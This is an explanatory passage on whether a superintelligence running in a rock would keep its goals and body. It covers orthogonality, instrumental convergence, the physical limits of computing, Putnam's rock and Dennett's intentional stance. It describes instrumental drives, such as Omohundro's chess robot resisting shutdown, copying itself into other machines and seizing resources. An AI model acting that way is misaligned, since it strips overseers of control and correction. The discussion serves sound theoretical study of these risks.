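# Would a superintelligence keep its goals and its physical form?

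## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least 2008 about how such a mind would behave, including whether it would keep its original goals and the physical material it runs on.

Both parts of the question arise for a hypothetical superintelligence that runs in one kilogram of ordinary rock. It has no chips or wiring, and the motion of the rock's atoms and electrons carries out its computation. Ordinary matter could in principle carry out a vast amount of computation, and Stephen Wolfram, on his Wolfram Science site, even claims that the microscopic changes in such matter are at some level no less sophisticated than those behind human thinking. If we assume for now that the mind exists, the questions are what it would do next and whether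 it would have any reason to remain a rock.

Its intelligence alone doesn't settle that, and neither does the chemistry of the stone. The answer turns on what the mind is trying to bring about. Three possible goals will serve as test cases throughout:

- D: compute as many digits of pi as possible.
- T: compute the first trillion digits of pi and nothing more.
- R: keep this very rock as it is.

D can never be completed. However many digits the mind has, one more is better, so it seems to have reason not to stop at a kilogram of stone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses nearly the same goal, calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely, to show how different an artificial mind's goals could be from human ones.

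T does have an end point. A mind with goal T is indifferent to any digit past the trillionth, so after that digit it seems to have no further use for the rock or for itself. Bostrom's paper describes a similar agent, whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. He doubts that it would simply stop at 32, and the same doubt applies to a mind with goal T.

With R, the mind values the rock itself. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the everyday example of someone who cares enormously about a particular oak tree and so won't fell it for timber, whatever most other people would do with an oak. But R doesn't specify where the mind itself must be. A mind with goal R could in principle move into a computer next door and guard the rock from there, provided it could get out without disturbing anything.

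The example also assumes that the mind can affect the outside world through something such as a cable, a robot arm, or a person who will follow its instructions. Without such a channel, it would stay where it was under all three goals.

### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Arbital gives the example of airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. A mind with some other final goal might likewise guard its power supply fiercely without valuing the power supply for its own sake.

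This distinction is easiest to miss in the case of survival. People tend to value staying alive for its own sake as well as for what it lets them do, but Bostrom points out that an artificial agent need not value it for its own sake. None of the three goals gives the mind in the rock a fear of death, and only R gives it an attachment to stone.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For D, the number could be the count of digits. For T, it could be the same count up to a trillion and constant after that. For R, it could be the number of years that this rock, not a replica, stays as it is. These numbers only measure preference. GreaterWrong's *Utility function* stresses that an agent pursuing chocolate ice cream is after the ice cream, not a separate thing called utility. An agent's behaviour can also fit a utility function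 that it doesn't represent internally.

Agents rarely know for certain what an action will lead to. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an action A with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on:

EU(A) = P(o₁ given A) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ given A) × U(o₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker gets 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

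Suppose the three outcomes keep their order but the gaps between them change, so that staying dry with the umbrella scores 4, getting wet scores 2, and staying dry without the umbrella scores 8. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the umbrella should stay at home. The decision depends on the gaps as well as the order. (Doubling every number, or adding 5 to each, would change no decision.) Likewise, in the rock example, knowing that a mind prefers more digits to fewer isn't enough to predict whether it would gamble the machinery it has on a chance of something faster. That depends on how much more it values an enormous number of digits than a large one.

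Expected utility theory is primarily an account of how one should choose, and according to the same encyclopedia entry, it often predicts human choices badly. Applying it to a superintelligence assumes that a very capable mind would follow it more closely than people do.

### Substrate and body

A mind's substrate is the physical material and machinery it runs on. Its body is the substrate plus the sensors and moving parts that connect the mind to the world. A human's substrate is roughly the brain, and the body adds eyes, hands and so on. For the mind in the rock, the substrate is a kilogram of minerals, and the body also includes any cable or arm that connects it to its surroundings.

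*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that intelligence doesn't require a body. It responds to the objection that computers have bodies too by claiming that a computer's physical form doesn't influence its computations. Someone could accept both claims and still hold that every mind has to run on something physical.

"Leaving the rock" is also ambiguous. The mind might move, or it might stay and make a successor (a copy, a modified version or a new system) to carry on its work. It might also keep the rock and add to it.

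### The two theses

In his paper, Bostrom makes two claims about intelligent agents that much of what follows relies on or disputes. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit in principle on which final goals it could have. He pictures intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent.

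Bostrom defines intelligence fairly narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his thesis requires only that such a man could still be a superb planner.

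He allows that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a highly intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, and it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they intended. For the rock, the thesis means that the mind's intelligence doesn't rule out D, T or R, however pointless they may look.

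The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Arbital defines convergence more exactly. A policy is a complete plan of action, and X is a class of policies, such as all those in which the agent gathers more resources. An agent with utility function U picks the policy with the highest expected U. X is convergent if, for most utility functions, the best policy the agent can find is in X. The threshold for "most" is 90% of all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions, an admittedly arbitrary figure. The entry doesn't propose actually counting them, so deciding whether a given X meets the threshold takes informed judgement.

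X has to beat the other available options, not just doing nothing. If you want to be in San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a ticket is better than staying at home but worse than paying $400. Similarly, a mind in a rock does better than a mind with no substrate, but that isn't a reason to stay in the rock. The thesis also describes a default with exceptions, and a mind with goal R may be one of them, at least for this particular kilogram of matter.

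Before Bostrom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew up a list of supposedly convergent goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He calls them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example, from a talk on the paper that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. He claims that unless its designers take great care, the robot will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, all to serve its goal of playing chess. His list and Bostrom's overlap heavily, and four headings cover both.

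| Instrumental goal | In Bostrom | In Omohundro |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-preservation | Self-protection |
| Goal preservation | Goal-content integrity | Preserving the utility function |
| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement; technological perfection | Self-improvement; becoming rational |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition | Acquiring space, time, free energy and matter |

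Goal preservation means keeping one's present final goals unchanged, because an agent that still has its goals tomorrow is more likely to act on them then. The lists match only loosely in the third row, since Bostrom's technological perfection includes factories and spacecraft as well as better algorithms, while Omohundro's rationality is mostly about removing inconsistencies. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles until its fuel runs out, because it always prefers another city to the one it is in.

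Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He notes that many people file tax returns, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. The mind in the rock might likewise seek more matter without feeling an urge to.

### Goals and intelligence, goals and material

Substrate independence is the claim that the same mind, with the same goals, could run in different materials. It is a separate claim from orthogonality. Writers more often apply the term to consciousness. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, describes it as the hypothesis that consciousness is a functional pattern separable from its medium, much as software is from hardware. The rock example depends on whether goals are separable in that way, which someone could accept while denying that consciousness is.

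Orthogonality is about how goals relate to intelligence, and substrate independence is about how they relate to material. Either could be true without the other. If minds can run only in living neurons, but any degree of intelligence can go with any goal in those minds, then orthogonality holds for all possible minds and substrate independence fails, so a rock could never pursue a goal. If instead any mind can run in neurons, silicon or granite, but every mind above a certain level of intelligence comes to care about the same thing, such as the welfare of others, then substrate independence holds and orthogonality fails. Moving a mind into a rock would not change its goals, but no superintelligence would have goal D.

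The literature contains arguments of both types. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects orthogonality as biologically and psychologically unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence involves values from the start. This objection does not concern the material a mind is made of. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) denies that intelligence is strictly substrate-independent, because the physical properties of a material limit how intelligent a system made of it can be. If that is right, a stone might be less suited to supporting a mind than a brain is, but this leaves open whether a mind in either would have a goal such as calculating digits of pi.

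Questions about a superintelligence's goals and its physical form are sometimes treated together. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell moves from research on embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on having a body, to doubts about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Her further claim that human intelligence is tightly bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self challenges the thesis. Dependence on a body alone wouldn't refute it, because intelligence might need a body and still be compatible with any goal.

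Bostrom treats the issues separately. He says that a detailed digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives, but warns that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle what happens to a goal when the mind that has it changes material.

### Four questions

What the mind in the rock would do therefore depends on four questions, and the later ones lean on the earlier.

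1. Does matter that computes have goals at all? If a stone can compute without pursuing anything, then D, T and R need some further basis.
2. Do goals depend on the material and body that carry them? If they do, a mind that left its rock might leave its goal behind as well.
3. Would a capable agent preserve its goals? A mind that starts with D and drifts to something else gives no firm ground for predictions about its body.
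4. Would it preserve its body, leave it or enlarge it?

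## How much computing a rock can do, and whether it does any

A kilogram of matter could do an enormous amount of computation if someone arranged it the right way. It is harder to say whether an ordinary stone already does any, and the answer depends on what counts as computing.

### Two claims about ordinary rock

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram expects engineers to eventually build the thinking of one person, or even billions, into a fairly small piece of material, with each part of that thinking corresponding to a microscopic pattern of changes in the atoms. But the electrons in an ordinary rock already move in complicated ways, and he holds that this motion may "in a fundamental sense be doing no less" than the engineered material.

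His reason is the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which came out of his experiments with cellular automata. The simplest type is a row of black or white cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Most of the simple rules produce simple patterns, but one that Wolfram calls rule 30 starts from a single black cell and produces a pattern so irregular that Mathematica, his company's software, has used it to generate random numbers. In his talk *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, Wolfram (2010) says the principle is roughly that once a system's behaviour passes a very low threshold of complexity, its computations are exactly as sophisticated as those of any other system above the threshold. A weather system's computations would then be as sophisticated as a brain's.

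The evidence for this is partial. Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s that a single machine, now called a universal machine, could run any computation given the right program. Wolfram's principle predicts that very simple systems will often be universal, and he cites two that turned out to be universal, a cellular automaton and a tiny Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape). Neither result is about the electrons in a piece of granite. A universal machine also needs a suitable program before it does anything in particular, so a machine that could run a chess program isn't playing chess until it is given one.

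Wolfram applies the principle to a far future in which people are entirely digital and exist only as the motions of atoms and electrons in one lump of material. He claims that no abstract computational test could distinguish this lump from an ordinary one. In his view, the difference is historical, because the lump's patterns descend from human lives. *The Box of a Trillion Souls*, a segment by The World on his ideas about immortality, takes its title from this scenario.

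Even if he is right, two equally sophisticated computations can still be different. Someone who wants the next digit of pi needs a system that computes pi, and an equally sophisticated system that computes something else won't help.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "How Smart Is a Rock?", the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) makes a more modest claim about rocks. A kilogram of rock contains about 10²⁵ atoms, which share electrons, change their spins and generate rapidly moving electromagnetic fields. Kurzweil cites an experiment that stored 1,024 bits in a molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms, or just over 50 bits per hydrogen atom, and puts the rock's memory at 10²⁷ bits or more. If each bit changes 10¹⁵ times a second, the rock performs about 10⁴² calculations a second. That is ten trillion times the capacity of all human brains together, using his highest estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations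 a second per brain.

Almost none of this activity is useful, because the arrangement of the atoms is effectively random. Kurzweil allows that someone could store perhaps a thousand bits on the rock's surface, which is 10⁻²⁴ of its theoretical memory. He counts dropping the rock to find out how long a fall takes as about one calculation a second, for an efficiency of 10⁻⁴². Someone would have to reorganise the rock's particles to turn it into a computer.

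### The speed limit for one kilogram

A computer works by switching bits, so its top speed depends on how quickly a physical system can pass from one distinguishable state to another. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived from this a limit for whole computers:

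maximum operations per second = 2E / (π × ħ)

The computer's design doesn't change the total number of operations it can perform per second. If an engineer divides the same energy among twice as many logic gates (the components that carry out single operations), each gate runs half as fast.

If a one-kilogram computer could use all its mass as energy, it would have about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²) and could perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the limit is about a thousand times lower for computers that do many things in parallel, and about a billion times lower for those that work one step at a time.

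No rock could come near these rates, because almost all of its energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. Lloyd therefore also considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and uses the natural electromagnetic interactions between nuclei and electrons to perform logic operations. With around 10²⁵ nuclei and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, it would reach about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

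An unmodified rock has even less available energy than that machine. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001), Lloyd specifies that E in the formula means energy above the ground state, the lowest energy the system can have. A system in its ground state doesn't pass from one distinguishable state to another, even if we picture its electrons as orbiting. A kilogram of rock at room temperature contains roughly 10⁵ joules of heat, for which the formula gives about 6 × 10³⁸ operations a second.

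Kurzweil's 10⁴² is hard to reconcile with this. By the same formula, it would take about 1.7 × 10⁸ joules, or around 100 electronvolts per atom, whereas the bonds that hold a rock together amount to a few electronvolts per atom. Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ takes about one electronvolt per atom, which is at least the right scale for chemistry. So Kurzweil's figure for a cool rock is probably too high by a factor of a hundred or more. This hardly weakens his general point, since 6 × 10³⁸ is still billions of times his own estimate for all human brains.

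At one bit per atom, a kilogram of rock could also store about 3 × 10²⁴ decimal digits of pi. The trillion digits in goal T would take up less than a trillionth of that space, but a mind with goal D would eventually fill the whole rock.

A mind in a rock with one cable could send out only a small fraction of what it computed. Lloyd estimates that a computer with 10²³ bits of memory and a connection that carries 10¹² bits a second would take about 10,000 years to read and write its entire memory in sequence.

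### Heat, and how reversible computing avoids it

Speed isn't the only physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that destroying information has an unavoidable cost in heat. The logical operation AND, for example, takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output alone doesn't reveal which. The laws of physics don't let that information vanish, so unless the computer keeps it in another bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum cost of erasing one bit is

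k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The rate at which a rock can shed heat limits how many bits it can erase each second. A one-kilogram sphere of typical rock has a radius of about 4.5 centimetres and a surface area of about 0.025 square metres. At 300 kelvin it radiates about 11 watts, which allows at most about 4 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. This assumes cold surroundings, such as deep space. In a warm room the rock would absorb nearly as much radiation as it gave off and would need another form of cooling.

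If Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter erased one bit in every operation, then at 10⁴⁰ operations a second it would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the rock computed this way and had to stay at 300 kelvin, heat would limit it to less than a billionth of a billionth of the speed its energy allows.

Reversible computing avoids this by not erasing anything. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has no minimum energy requirement, because anyone who has the output can work out the input. AND can also be made reversible with a Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the last one only if the other two are both 1. If the last bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits.

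In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can use reversible operations alone. To avoid filling up with intermediate results, the computer can run forwards to the answer, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the whole calculation backwards, which returns its working space to the starting state. Lloyd compares the energy to a loan, which the computer takes from a store such as a battery, uses in a logic gate and returns afterwards. In this way, the mind in the rock could calculate pi with no minimum energy loss per step, as long as it had blank memory for the digits.

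Even reversible computing produces some heat when it makes errors, because correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong. To stay within 11 watts at 10⁴⁰ operations a second, the rock could make no more than about 4 errors in every 10¹⁹ operations. Kurzweil acknowledges the problem and uses an error rate of one in 10¹⁰ as an illustration. At his own figure of 10⁴² calculations a second, that rate would produce about 290 gigawatts of heat, enough to vaporise the stone almost instantly. Reversible logic avoids the heat in principle, but the rock would also have to be extremely reliable.

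| One kilogram of matter | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| All mass used as energy (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations |
| Ordinary rock (Kurzweil) | 10⁴² operations |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ operations |
| Rock with only its heat at room temperature | 6 × 10³⁸ operations |
| Bit erasures at 300 kelvin, by radiation alone | 4 × 10²¹ erasures |

### At the limit it isn't a rock

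To reach the figure at the top of the table, the computer has to convert its matter into energy. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram in a volume of one litre would then have a memory of about 2 × 10³¹ bits and a temperature of about 6 × 10⁸ kelvin. He describes a typical state of this memory as a plasma (a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms) and compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if the computer made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations, he estimates that correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

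Squeezing the kilogram further wouldn't make it faster. In Lloyd's extreme case, a black hole, it would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but with far less memory, and it would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. He warns that nobody may ever reach these limits. They do show that the fastest possible kilogram of matter isn't a stone, so a mind couldn't both run at maximum speed and stay solid.

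### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

All of these figures are upper limits on what a rock could compute. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, in one sense, an ordinary rock already performs every computation. He was attacking functionalism, the view that having a mind means having the right functional organisation, which many functionalists understand as running the right computation.

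His argument uses finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. In the simplest kind, nothing comes in from outside. David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's construction roughly like this:

1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
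2. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals, and let s₁ to s₇ stand for the collections of physical states that the rock passes through in each.
3. Choose an automaton. Putnam picks one that alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
5. Let a stand for A and b stand for B. Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through ABABABA.

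The argument works for any choice of automaton. A program that prints the digits of pi also goes through a sequence of states, so one could pair the rock's state in each minute with the program's state at each step and claim that the rock had computed 3.141592. If running the right program is enough for a mind, the rock has every mind that such an automaton could describe.

According to Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition*, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (Norton, 2009), an account of a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, explains the reasoning. A wall contains so many atoms and interactions that some pattern among them probably matches the activity inside a computer running a word processor. Searle's version needs a complicated wall, whereas Putnam's needs only an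 object that never repeats itself.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only what happened to occur between 12:00 and 12:07. For a system to implement an automaton, it must also be true that if the system were in a given state, it would go on to the right next state. Chalmers doesn't rest his case on the complaint that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is a ridiculous thing to call a physical state, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

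The rock fails this test in two ways. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that isn't on the list, so its step from a to b wasn't reliable. An automaton may also have rules for states that never come up in a particular run, such as "C leads to D". Putnam's mapping gives no physical counterpart for C, and even if it did, there is no reason to think the rock would follow the rule.

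Chalmers then shows that a small change to Putnam's argument preserves much of its result. He considers an object with a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whichever of many positions it is put. Each dial position gives a separate, reliable run of states, and together the runs cover every state of the automaton, including those that didn't come up. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. He thinks most physical systems contain a dial, such as marks on a rock, and probably a clock.

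Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too trivial to describe a mind. They go through a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy, whereas a thinking system would have acted differently in different circumstances. Adding inputs helps, but not enough. For example, one machine might answer 0 to every number, while another checks whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. Chalmers finds that the first machine, once it has a dial and a record of its past inputs, counts as an implementation of the second.

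His solution is what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of separate components, like the contents of the cells in a computer's memory. To implement one, an object needs a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require, for all combinations of values and inputs. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex program. A brain or a laptop might, but a stone almost certainly doesn't meet it for a program that computes pi.

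Some philosophers doubt that unrealised possibilities should matter so much. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that over a finite period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the particular sequence of states the automaton goes through as it runs a program. Chalmers himself mentions a related worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a brain connection while it is idle would remove some of the brain's possible responses, but it's hard to believe that this would change conscious experience. Chalmers says that this argument needs a full treatment of its own.

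The worry is much stronger about whether the mind in the rock is conscious than about whether it is an agent, because an agent has to cope with whatever happens. A recording of a chess champion's game contains all the right moves, but it can't respond if the opponent plays something new.

Chalmers's stricter definition rules out minds in ordinary stones, but Shagrir argues that even under this definition, a single physical system may implement several automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, that system might have several different minds.

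### Who does the work?

In 2011, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what it would take to use a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. To get a move out of it, a player would need a way to translate the position on the board into a starting state of the water, and a way to translate the water's final state into a good move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such method would have to solve the chess problem itself. The player could then do just as well without the waterfall, using about the same time and memory. He offers this as a conjecture, since a proof would require detailed knowledge of how waterfalls behave.

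The pi example shows the same thing on a small scale. After seven minutes, the labels on the rock's states read 3.141592, and the next digit should be 6. Watching the rock for another minute won't reveal the 6, because somebody has to work it out independently to know which label to attach. Norton had a similar hunch during Sprevak's talk that the map from the rock to the computation would need to be as richly structured as a computer.

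Aaronson turns the point into a general test. The claim that a rock's motion is equivalent to a chess computation is meaningful only if a translator too weak to play chess could convert one into the other. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, use a similar rule. To identify the hardest problems that computers can solve efficiently, they translate one problem into another using only machines with very little memory. A more powerful translator could solve the original problem itself, which would make every problem count as the hardest.

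This test also depends on how the object would behave from other starting states, because a chess player needs help with more than one position. Anyone who agrees with Bishop that counterfactuals can't count will therefore object to Aaronson as much as to Chalmers. According to Norton, Sprevak favoured two other responses. One is antirealism, which says that whether something is a computer is up to the people who use it. The other, Sprevak's own proposal, is that computers work on representations that somebody has created, so a brick wall could be a computer for aliens who had found suitable representations in it. On both views, the wall can be a computer only once somebody treats it as one.

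Sprevak's two options fit the mind in the rock poorly, because a system that can steer a robot arm does so whether or not anyone regards it as a computer. Chalmers and Aaronson give better guidance. On either account, something must have arranged the atoms so that they respond correctly to inputs they haven't yet received, and so that they can answer a question sent down the cable without the sender having to work out the answer first. Cleverly labelling an ordinary stone isn't enough. The result could still be a solid kilogram of mineral, provided that its erasures and errors stayed within a few thousand billion billion a second, the most whose heat its surface can radiate away.

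## What makes a physical object have a goal

Having a goal must take more than computing. A pocket calculator that displays 3.141592 doesn't want the next digit, and a rock whose atoms someone had arranged to compute pi might not want it either. Two philosophers, three centuries apart, described objects that seem to want only to carry on as they are, and their examples help show what else a goal requires.

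### A thinking stone and a contented lectern

In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza wrote to G. H. Schuller about a stone that keeps moving after something has pushed it. Spinoza thought that if the stone could think, and knew that it was trying its hardest to keep going, it would believe itself completely free and suppose that it kept moving only because it wished to. He thought people believe themselves free in the same way, because they are aware of their desires but not of what causes them.

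The stone would follow the same path without its thoughts. So even a stone that is conscious and wants to keep moving isn't yet an agent in the sense used here, because it doesn't choose anything.

Spinoza also held a more general doctrine. In his *Ethics* he claims that each thing, so far as its own power allows, "strives to persevere in its being". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza*, this striving isn't conscious effort, since the principle covers bodies as well as minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza’s Psychological Theory* adds that he took it to be the essence of any finite thing, including a human mind. His argument is that nothing contains within itself the means of its own destruction, so each thing opposes whatever would destroy it. (The philosopher Jonathan Bennett accused him of several fallacies on the way to this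 conclusion.)

If the doctrine holds, every rock and every puddle has something like goal R. A striving that everything shares can't explain why one kilogram of matter would push a hammer away while another would lie still.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) says in *True Believers* that if an object were an agent whenever we could correctly predict its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and desires, then everything would be an agent. His example is the lectern in a lecture room. We could treat it as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that it will stay where it is.

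### Every behaviour maximises something

The same trick works for any object. Write down everything the object ever does and call that history h\*. Then define a utility function:

U(h) = 1 if h is exactly h\*, and 0 otherwise

Any physical object perfectly maximises some utility function U, if U is defined to be highest for whatever the object does. A rock that stays on a hillside acts as if it wanted to stay there. If it rolls down, it acts as if it wanted to roll down, and if frost splits it, as if it wanted to split. Nobody can write U down without already knowing the object's behaviour, so U predicts nothing. Putnam's argument that a rock implements every finite automaton has much the same weakness.

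*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) defines mathematically when an observer may describe a system as having a goal. The system takes in sensor readings and produces actions, step by step. The observer imagines surroundings for it and an event that counts as success. If the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance that success happens at least once in those surroundings, the observer may consistently describe the system as having that goal and believing itself to be in those surroundings. Every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial.

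*Formalising the intentional stance 2*, a companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), contains the proofs. It also proves a sharper result, that a system's behaviour is the *only* best behaviour for some imagined goal and surroundings exactly when it is deterministic (involves no chance). For deterministic behaviour, the proof uses the trick with h\* again, with surroundings in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, then so is each ingredient, so the mixture can't be the only best option.

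Nobody can identify the agents in the world just by asking which objects behave optimally for some goal, because a clock also behaves optimally for some goal. McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a no-go theorem.

It is also hard to tell an agent's goals from its beliefs by watching its behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent enters environment X if its first step succeeds and environment Y if it fails, but it can't tell which one it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. An agent that needs only one success should choose B even if X is 90% likely, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent thought it was in Y.

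McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't yet say which descriptions are better than others. That is the part the rock example needs.

### Dennett's test

Dennett argues that a description of an object in terms of goals has to help us predict what the object will do. He distinguishes three ways to make such predictions. From the physical stance, we use the object's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

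The intentional stance works well on people, most mammals and chess computers, and even a little on lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths, which was useful advice for protecting a water pump. The stance fails on a lectern because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and picked its beliefs and desires to fit.

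One objection is that the test measures our ignorance. A good engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat as wanting anything, and a being with perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't need to think of people that way. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett asks why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations of behaviour, which are deeper and can be more precise. One possible reply is that we often don't know the chemistry, and Bennett notes that Dennett sometimes resorts to this reply.

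Dennett's better reply imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, agreeing that her husband will bring his boss home to dinner and pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. If the Martian has no idea of beliefs and desires, the human's success looks like magic to him. He also misses the fact that the car would still have arrived if it had needed to take another route. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is a "perfectly objective" matter.

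A system with a goal reaches the same result from many starting points and despite many disturbances. A falling stone doesn't, because if it hits a ledge, it stays there. This seems to me the part of Dennett's case that carries over best to a mind made of rock.

Dennett treats having a goal as a matter of degree. A simple thermostat barely qualifies, because its inner states are hardly about temperature. With a different sensor and switch, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it could also see people shivering, work out from the date and its location that the weather was probably cold, and shop around for fuel, it would be very hard to find another job it could do without changes to its internal organisation. Similarly, a mechanism in the rock that only counted to a trillion could be counting anything, but a system that checked its digits of pi by a second method,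 repaired its memory and looked for faster algorithms would fit very few descriptions other than computing pi.

According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), on views like Dennett's, a system has beliefs and desires only if describing it that way explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. Some philosophers add background conditions that the system must also meet.

### Agents and devices

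"Explains it better" is still vague. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make it precise by treating "agent" and "device" as rival hypotheses about an object. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. An agent acts, most of the time, in whatever way best serves some goal. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

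For example, if the observed behaviour had a probability of 1 in 1,000 for an agent and 1 in 9,000 for a device, the object would have a 90% probability of being an agent.

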